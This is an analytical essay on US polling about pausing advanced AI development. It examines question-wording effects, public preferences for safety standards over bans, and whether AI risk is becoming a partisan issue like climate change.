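Sanders and Casar's bill would pause the most advanced AI development, and its supporters and opponents can both cite polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 people. In that survey, 63% of likely voters chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's over no regulation, while 21% chose the ban over mandatory safety standards.

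A politician could truthfully quote either figure alone, but interpreting them together requires some idea of how people answer questions about a policy they have probably never discussed.

### How people answer questions they haven't thought about

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and made up an answer on the spot, which political scientists call a non-attitude. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people's answers unstable even if their opinions were settled.

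Rethink Priorities worried that its own poll on AI might be collecting "pseudo-opinions" of this kind. But few people can be answering the simplest question about AI policy at random. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% weren't sure. People picking among the four answers at random would say "too slowly" a quarter of the time, and only 2% of respondents said it, so at most about 8% can have answered at random.

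The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that most people have a mix of considerations about an issue, rather than a settled opinion or none at all, and answer questions using whichever considerations come to mind. Suppose Ellen has ten considerations about an AI pause. Six favour it, including her nephew's job hunt, and four count against it, including a cousin whose tumour an AI spotted early. If she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, she supports a pause 67% of the time, because 80 of the 120 possible sets of three contain at least two in favour.

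If the pollster mentions a reason for a pause, that reason takes up one of the three places. Ellen then supports a pause unless both of the other considerations count against it, which happens in 6 of 45 cases, so her chance of supporting it rises to 87%. If the pollster instead mentions a reason against a pause, she supports it only if both of the others favour it, and her chance falls to 33%. The numbers are invented, but they show how one sentence in a question could turn a large majority into a minority even though people's considerations stay the same.

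Wording matters less if nearly all of a person's considerations favour the same side. If nine of Ellen's ten favoured a pause, she would still support it 80% of the time after hearing a reason against it. Considerations could line up this way because of what the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues called the affect heuristic, in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much they like or dislike it overall. In an experiment published in 2000, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimates of its risks, although the text didn't mention risks. Yet dangerous technologies are often very useful, since people would otherwise have given them up.

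Some of Rethink Priorities' results look like the affect heuristic. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry about AI better than expecting it to cause extinction did, and people who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Rethink Priorities suggests that the question about good and harm may be a catch-all for how people feel about AI. These correlations would also appear if people reasoned carefully, because expecting a technology to do harm is a good reason to want less of it. People who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely also tended to support a pause more, so general dislike of AI may not be the whole explanation.

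### Two questions from April 2023

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, two pollsters asked Americans about the pause it proposed. On 3 April, YouGov found that 69% supported it. Rethink Priorities polled later that month and estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had. YouGov's wording sounds more like a consensus, since "some" could mean a dozen. YouGov also quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and gave no opposing view. Rethink Priorities briefly described what "other technology leaders" thought and offered a neutral answer. Both pollsters asked about only some kinds of AI work and didn't expect respondents to know which.

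Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain its lower figure. YouGov's second poll that month, which randomly assigned people to different wordings, gives some reason to doubt this. Support was 61% among people who read about the letter and 60% among those who also read a statement of opposition. With only about 330 people in each group, the poll could have missed a real difference of several points, but probably not a large one.

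Support among people who read about the letter had been 8 points higher in YouGov's first poll, taken only days earlier. The second poll used a different sample and asked about the pause after a series of questions about extinction. If thinking about extinction made people want a pause, support should have been higher in the second poll.

Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% supported a pause, 9 points below the 60% who did in YouGov's poll after reading both sides. Opposition was 4 points higher, and the share who took neither side was 5 points higher. Some people who chose the neutral answer might otherwise have said they somewhat supported a pause, and differences between the samples could explain the rest. In all these versions, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

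The length of the pause may matter even less to people than the wording of the question does. YouGov asked about a six-month pause, while the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked about an "immediate pause" that would last until someone proved AI safe, which 64% supported. Attitudes to AI had worsened between the two polls, so they don't show how the same people would compare the two pauses. But an indefinite pause could destroy an AI company that would only be inconvenienced by a six-month one, so we'd expect a larger difference in support if people were weighing the policies themselves. The affect heuristic would explain why the difference wasn't larger, because people who dislike AI can express that by supporting either pause.

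### What people choose when there are alternatives

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll gave Americans four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

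That 30% is less than half the Future of Life Institute's 64%, although the policies are similar. Quinnipiac's condition was also easier to meet, since evaluating a system's safety is less demanding than proving it safe. And Quinnipiac asked just after a month of warnings about extinction, which should have raised support for stopping. The most likely explanation is that many people who agree to a pause want AI companies to be more careful, so they choose the most cautious answer available. When slowing down is an option, most of them prefer it. CBS News also concluded from its September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

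The June survey shows the effect more clearly, because only the alternative to the ban changed. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) would choose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. These answers are consistent for a voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least.

When pollsters ask only whether people support a pause, respondents have to imagine the alternative themselves. Around half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". If they compared a pause with that future, their choice was similar to the one in the June survey, between a ban and no regulation. The two surveys produced almost the same result.

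Support for banning data centres also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred a ban. When the data centre came with safety requirements and job protections, 38% preferred a ban and 47% accepted the data centre.

The wording of these comparisons favored mandatory standards, however. The AI Policy Institute described the standards as including guardrails to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and to keep AI from evading human control. A voter who believes the standards would do this has no reason to want a ban. Many campaigners want a pause because they think nobody yet knows how to write such a standard. The survey can't show what people would choose if they heard that the standards might not work.

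People seem much readier to forbid a future technology than to stop current work. In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built. Even for expert-level AI, which is less advanced, a majority chose a halt over the other answers available, with 40% wanting one until the technology was safe and controllable and 17% wanting nobody ever to build it.

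Support was higher in these results than Quinnipiac's 30% partly because the questions asked about "superhuman AI", which people find frightening, whereas a halt to "powerful AI systems" might also stop work on the chatbots people use. The wording also raised support. The 82% came from a statement that respondents could only agree or disagree with, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this subject, described the technologies to its respondents before asking about them.

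The other common question is whether AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults thought so in late September, while about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

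| Poll | What people responded to | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for | Support or oppose | 69% support |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause that "some" technology leaders wanted and others didn't | Support, oppose or neutral | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | Support or not | 64% support |
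| Balara, December 2025 | How to develop AI | Carefully, to manage risks, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | How to govern the most advanced AI | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
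| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | How to govern the most advanced AI | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What US AI companies should do | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

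The share of people who thought AI was moving too quickly changed little in 2026. It was 63% in Pew's February survey, 63% in a July YouGov poll and 64% in an AP-NORC poll that began 16 days after Jacob Coxon resigned. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a higher figure, 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The later figures don't suggest that September's warnings persuaded many more people that AI was moving too fast.

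People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a law to slow it, just as parents complain that their children are growing up too fast without expecting anyone to intervene.

### Does support survive a change of wording?

The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. The least popular version, in which the government would test the strongest models for threats to national security, had 59% support. The most popular, which asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, had 78%. No version had more than 24% opposition.

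The institute concludes that support persists across wordings, and it is right about the direction of opinion. The eight questions also covered different policies, so part of the 19-point range may reflect real differences in how much people like those policies. But the institute chose all the wordings. It reports that it paired most options with their strongest objection, yet its option of no regulation only made users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI, and left out benefits a company lobbyist would have mentioned, such as cures for cancer.

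Other organisations have found similar support for checking AI before its release. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, reports that 76% of 2,000 adults thought companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 12% disagreed. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release. Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign for regulation, found that 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

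That last phrase is meant to make people consider a downside, but for the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, slower development is a benefit.

### Making people weigh one goal against another

Researchers can learn more by making people trade one thing they want for another. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between made-up proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Before each topic, participants read a balanced account of its benefits and risks.

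Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that aimed at innovation. The other two features had only about a quarter as much effect. Since one proposal in each pair has to win, a gap of 12 points means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. These figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same goal. If the goals varied independently, that was half of all pairs, and safety won about 62% of the rest, because

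½ × 50% + ½ × 62% = 56%.

This preference is clear but much narrower than the 80 to 20 split in the Fox News poll. Fox's respondents considered only one question, while Lundgren and Tallberg's also had to think about who would be in charge and where the rules would apply. About four in ten chose innovation over safety, either because they preferred the proposal's other features or because they valued innovation more. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety, but whether they were on the left or right made no difference.

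All of the proposals were forms of regulation, and none included a pause. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the middle of the scale. The experiment shows what people want regulation to achieve, but not how much innovation they would give up for it.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation takes people through the arguments before asking for a decision. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, it surveyed 1,202 adults for about 20 minutes each in the summer of 2025. One proposal in the survey would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before anyone could use them. Participants read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in turn, and rated how convincing each was.

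Majorities found all ten arguments convincing, with 77% to 84% of people convinced by each argument in favour and 59% to 69% by each argument against. As Zaller's theory would predict, people had good reasons on both sides in mind at once. Yet when they had to decide at the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

Their support was a little weaker than the 79% suggests. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal 6 or higher. The Program for Public Consultation didn't ask respondents for a decision before presenting the arguments, so nobody knows how many people changed their minds. A test before release is also much less restrictive than a pause, because a company whose program failed could fix it and try again, and could train a more powerful one in the meantime.

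### Lost benefits and China

One of the Maryland arguments was that too much caution would hurt innovation, raise prices for consumers and deprive people of "many possible benefits of AI". Sixty per cent found this convincing. Since 79% favoured testing, at least 39% of participants must have found the argument convincing and still favoured testing. They seem to have thought that testing was worth these losses.

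The most convincing argument against testing appealed to distrust of government. It held that federal bureaucrats would build their own bias into the tests, and 69% found it convincing. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* likewise reports that 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A campaign against a pause might therefore do better by attacking the officials who would enforce it than by warning that it would delay cures.

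President Trump has argued against slowing down because it would give China an advantage, but this doesn't seem to be most people's chief concern. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to the Associated Press. The Fox News poll included the argument about China in one of its answers, and only about 2 in 10 people chose it. But the question didn't say that the United States might fall behind, so the careful approach seemed to have no drawback.

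The Maryland survey came closest to spelling out that drawback, though for weapons rather than for AI development. It asked about an international treaty to ban weapons that choose when to fire without a human decision. One argument against the treaty was that countries and terrorist groups outside it would have an advantage, and that the United States "should not tie our arm behind our back". The same argument included the claim that such weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so the results don't show how convincing people found the point about rivals on its own. Sixty per cent found the argument convincing, and 74% still favoured working towards the treaty.

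An American pause might have less support than a treaty, because it would bind only American companies, while a treaty would bind every country that signed it. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and that Chinese participants preferred national regulation. In the June survey, 55% of American voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, a much smaller majority than for an off switch (86%) or testing before release.

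None of these polls asked whether the United States should halt AI development if China continued. A pollster could test whether conditions like this affect support by describing the same pause to four randomly assigned groups. The first group would read only that description. The second would also read that China had agreed to pause, the third that China had refused, and the fourth that the pause would delay new medicines by five years. If support were about the same in all four groups, people would either be unusually committed to a pause or not be paying attention to the details. Asking them what they had just read would help distinguish these explanations.

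### What a politician can infer

A politician can be confident that most voters want AI development to be slower and safer. Majorities say so whether or not the pollster campaigns for regulation, in both random samples and opt-in panels, and after reading arguments on both sides. Promising mandatory testing carries particularly little political risk. The affect heuristic may have produced many of these answers, but opinions that come from dislike can still be stable and affect how people vote.

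An immediate halt has a smaller base of committed support, perhaps a fifth to a third of the public. Whether a majority favors it depends on the alternative. A candidate who supports a temporary ban would be on the majority's side by 63% to 17% against an opponent who wants no regulation, but in the minority by 21% to 66% against one who proposes mandatory standards. AI companies that fear a ban therefore have a reason to support some standards, and few voters could tell strict standards from weak ones.

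A rule that prevents companies from building superhuman AI before they can control it looks more popular than a halt to present work, although no poll has yet compared it with ordinary safety standards. Such a rule would have to specify who judges whether companies have met that condition, and no choice has majority support. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, Balara reports. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

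A senator who votes against Sanders and Casar's bill could truthfully tell most of her constituents that they would rather have safety standards than a ban, but she would need to have voted for such standards herself. If Congress passes neither standards nor a ban, voters will again be comparing a ban with no regulation.

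## Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue, and does that matter?

A Republican senator has to consider that President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and that her voters may come to agree with him. Most voters in both parties currently want safety rules. But Democrats and Republicans once held similar views on climate change too, until their leaders took opposite sides.

### How leaders divide their supporters

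An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or other prominent person that people use to form an opinion. A voter who trusts Bernie Sanders on health care but has no time to study AI policy can adopt his view of AI. When the leaders of two parties send opposite cues, their supporters' views diverge, which political scientists call partisan polarization.

John Zaller's theory of how people answer survey questions also predicts that people who follow politics closely will change their views the most. They hear more cues and are better at recognising which ones come from their own side, so they accept those and resist the others. People who ignore politics miss most of the cues, so their views stay roughly the same.

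Suppose that 60% of each party supports an AI pause before Sanders endorses it and Trump condemns it. Attentive voters have an 80% chance of hearing their own side's position, and inattentive voters have a 20% chance. Half of those who hear it and disagree change their minds. These numbers are invented, and the averages assume that the parties are the same size.

| Support for a pause | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average |
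|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cues | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Attentive voters afterwards | 76% | 36% | 40 | 56% |
| Inattentive voters afterwards | 64% | 54% | 10 | 59% |

The average falls by at most 4 points, so a poll that reported only the total would miss almost everything that had happened.

Experiments confirm that party labels can change people's opinions. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed even a harsh policy if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed a generous one if they thought Republicans did. In a later experiment, 5,566 people read the Environmental Protection Agency's scientific case for spraying citrus crops with antibiotics. The agency had made the same case under Trump and Joe Biden, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either administration.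 Support was 26% lower when they attributed it to the administration of the party people opposed.

The political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that when people read a detailed description of a policy along with the parties' positions on it, the policy's content influenced them at least as much as those positions did. But few voters will read such a description of an AI bill.

### What happened to climate change

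Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap tracked the share of each party that said the effects had already begun.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

In 1988 the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect if he became president. Leaders drew further apart after 1997, when the Democratic vice-president, Al Gore, helped to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. Until 2008, the gap in public opinion grew mostly because the share of Democrats who were convinced rose by 24 points, while the Republican share fell by 6. In 2009, after Barack Obama became president, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions with only eight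 Republican votes. Between 2008 and 2010, the Republican share fell by another 13 points. The recession may explain part of this drop, since the Democratic share also fell.

A wide partisan gap can also develop when only one party's views change. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58% to 78% in the decade to 2022. The Republican share was about 23% at both the start and the end of that decade.

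McCright and Dunlap's data fit Zaller's prediction about attentive voters. Democrats who had more education, or who said they understood global warming well, were more concerned about it than other Democrats. Among Republicans, this relationship was weaker or reversed. If Republicans had simply lacked information, the best informed of them should have been the most worried.

It is less clear whose cues they were following. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that Republican politicians who denied climate change appeared in it fairly rarely. Democratic politicians appeared much more often, and Republican voters became more sceptical as Democrats' appearances increased. People may therefore reject a cause because the other party's leaders champion it, before their own leaders have said much about it. If so, Sanders could persuade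 Democrats to support efforts to prevent extinction while putting Republicans off.

### Where Democrats and Republicans stand on AI

Until recently, party affiliation only weakly predicted whether someone worried about AI. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that in April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten humanity's future.

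The clearest sign of polarization is that YouGov found concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 8 points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real. Republicans' concern about the threat from climate change also changed little after 2012.

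Party differences on other questions range from very large to almost none. The table compares answers from YouGov, the AI Policy Institute, Annenberg, the September poll *Trump and AI*, and the AP-NORC survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Fortune, October 2026 |
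| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov, September 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 |
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
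| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| The US should restrict AI exports to its adversaries | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |

Independents fell in between on how serious the risks are, with 45% calling them very serious.

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences on its safety questions "negligible", which is a little too strong. Its survey included only about 339 Republicans. If it included as many Democrats, the margin of error on the 5-point gap over an off switch would be about 7 points after allowing for weighting, so the true gap could be as large as 12 points. A question's wording could also create a gap. The institute reports that 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review of AI models before release. But Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans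 feel about AI?* reports support from 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans for what seems to be another version of the question in the same survey, which offered a "light touch" as the alternative. Republican politicians have praised light regulation for decades, so the phrase may have reminded people of their party loyalties.

Still, majorities of both parties support all of these rules. The parties have also moved in the same direction on data centres. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose between the spring and summer of 2026, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share of Republicans who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58%, though that change could be due to chance.

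### How both patterns can hold

A Republican who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can truthfully say that AI's risks aren't "very serious" and still want an off switch, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) supports this explanation, since its participants backed safety measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Republicans and Democrats can therefore differ in how much AI worries them without disagreeing about the rules.

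AI risk might become a partisan issue if the rules had obvious drawbacks. Slower development could mean losing ground to China, whereas an off switch has no obvious drawback. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which Americans were divided over whether losing ground would be acceptable. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. In the AP-NORC survey too, Republicans put more weight on competing with China and on economic growth, while Democrats put more on protecting the environment. Supporters of the two parties could agree on every rule in the AI Policy Institute's survey and still disagree about a pause.

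Voters in both parties can also agree on a rule while the parties fight bitterly over the issue. In 2021 Pew found that 92% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans wanted background checks on private gun sales, yet Congress has repeatedly failed to require them. Republican voters who favour checks don't usually punish a senator for opposing them.

Many Republicans also don't seem to know what Trump thinks about AI. In *Trump and AI*, nearly all Republican voters had an opinion of his overall performance, with 77% approving. On his AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. When asked what he prioritised, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. The poll took place on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump had dismissed fears of extinction. If most of his supporters didn't yet know his position, it could hardly have changed theirs. Zaller's theory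 predicts that the gap will widen as they find out, starting with those who follow politics most closely. No published poll seems to break down answers about AI extinction by both party and attention to politics, which would test this prediction.

Another possible reason concern has risen only among liberals is that people trust a powerful technology less when the other party is in charge of it. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures opinion daily, found that Republicans began to support AI development more than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. It suggests that support may depend on whether someone's own party holds power. If so, a Democratic president could reverse the gap in 2029. If people are instead following party leaders' cues about AI itself, the gap should last as long as those leaders disagree.

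### What the leaders have said, and whom voters trust

Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes Trump's approach to AI as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reports that he raged online against "doomers" in September. Trump was less confident in 2024, when he called AI "scary" and "dangerous", according to a commenter under the essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*.

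Sanders is the most prominent politician on the other side. In the Guardian in December 2025, he wrote that knowledgeable people feared a superintelligent AI could escape human control and threaten the entire human race. He is an independent who votes with the Democrats, but Rothschild describes the party as "all over the map" on AI.

Trump doesn't speak for all Republicans either. September's warnings alarmed Ted Cruz, and the same commenter names Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Marjorie Taylor Greene among the Republicans worried about AI. When Republican leaders wanted to stop states from regulating AI, Greene objected that we have "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 ...". *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts that those leaders twice tried and failed to put such a measure into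 larger bills, and that Trump then signed an executive order directing his officials to propose a light federal framework.

Republican voters seem to side with the critics. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said in Politico's *Poll* (2026) that these voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, based on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, reports that Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies.

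Neither party has a clear lead on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild reported on 15 September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. It was the only issue on which Republicans led, and they trailed by 7 points on the economy and 8 on the cost of living. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats. According to Fortune, few people in the AP-NORC survey thought either party had an advantage, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

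Many voters don't yet see a partisan difference on AI regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports whether respondents thought Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said "about the same", compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. However, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey but still very large. Most people were probably judging Harris and Trump in general rather than their AI policies, and they could judge a bill the same way as soon as one of the two endorsed it.

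### Could politicians divide the public over AI if they tried?

Two groups of researchers have reached different answers. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes Sophie Borwein and colleagues' survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how they expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies that would slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs already correlated with party preferences, so Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit them.

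Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how people respond when a politician talks about AI. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three statements by a fictitious politician about automation, AI and jobs. The optimistic statement promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from it, and the balanced one promised both. A control group read no statement.

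The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the statements mainly affected people who initially held the opposite view, so they brought the two sides closer together. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced this by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. About two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences.

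Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a bigger issue, but that may hold only for a politician whose party nobody knows. In real debates, people know whether Trump or Sanders is speaking, and they use the party label to decide whose arguments to resist. The experiment shows that arguments about AI and jobs don't have to divide people, but it didn't mention extinction and can't show what happens once parties adopt the arguments.

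No published experiment seems to have attached party labels to AI safety policies. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) came close, but it attached the labels to the misuse of AI rather than to a policy. It told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, and asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately. In one group of 1,477 people, who mostly liked the Republican Party, 41% said yes. Another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. Participants thought about their economic identity or another part of their identity, then divided $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. It has not yet reported results.

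*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats are the most likely to want AI companies to moderate what their systems produce, and attributes this partly to cues from party leaders. But people who already like regulation are also more likely to support the Greens, so surveys can't settle whether party leaders shape their supporters' views on AI.

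A cheap survey experiment could directly test whether a proposal's sponsor affects support for it. Researchers could describe the same conditional pause to four randomly assigned groups, telling one that Sanders proposed it, another that Hawley did, a third that both did, and the fourth nothing about the sponsor. If Republicans supported Hawley's pause much more than Sanders's, campaigners would know that the sponsor matters. If Republicans supported the joint version as much as Hawley's, adding a Republican co-sponsor would be enough to avoid losing their support.

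### Bipartisan, quiet or partisan?

People who want governments to limit AI disagree about what to do. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues for keeping the support of both parties by staying out of every other political fight. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then spends her spare time posting about housing policy. Her views on housing may be correct, but listeners will wonder how real the threat is, and those who disagree with her about housing will start to distrust her about the asteroid too.

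The essay argues that climate campaigners lost Republicans despite having a universal message, because fossil fuel companies spent heavily on presenting the issue as left-wing, the solutions resembled what the left already wanted, and campaigners confirmed Republicans' suspicions by taking up unrelated causes. It recommends that AI safety organisations take no position on other issues, that their public figures keep their opinions on those issues to themselves, and that they recruit champions in both parties. Republicans will hold the presidency until January 2029, so a movement that loses their support has no chance of a federal law before then unless Congress can override a veto.

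This is a sensible rule for a safety organisation, but it may not achieve much. Climate campaigners could not control industry money or the nature of the solutions, which are two of the essay's three causes of polarization on climate change. AI companies have money too, and "regulate the tech companies" already sounds left-wing to many people. The rule also conflicts with the strategy of allying with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. One commenter thinks avoiding the left has already done harm, because people worried about AI went to work for the companies building it instead of opposing them from outside.

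A second group would rather keep the issue quiet. Its members think that any issue important enough in American politics becomes partisan, whatever campaigners do. If so, drawing public attention to AI risk is dangerous, and the best time to pass a law is before most voters care. The political scientist Frances Lee found evidence for part of this view. Senators divided more along party lines on a subject when the president had made it part of his agenda, even on subjects that had little to do with ideology, such as space exploration.

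In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support for AI legislation in both parties, even for regulation. Legislators had no party line to follow, and sponsors could choose which existing area of policy a bill belonged to, a practice they call "subsystem shopping". A rule about how insurers use algorithms could pass as ordinary insurance regulation, whereas a bill about policing would have involved positions the parties had held for years.

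They also found that the opportunity shrank as lobbying became better organised, legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones, and AI became linked to issues already associated with one party. But the parties already differed in 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in those years and found Republicans less supportive of regulating AI.

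It is too late to keep extinction risk out of the news, and Trump has already taken a position on it. Congress might still pass smaller measures without much public attention, such as giving the federal AI testing office a legal basis, which about two-thirds of each party supported in the AI Policy Institute's survey. But nobody could halt the country's most valuable industry without the public noticing. Quiet negotiations also favour the AI companies, because they have the most lobbyists.

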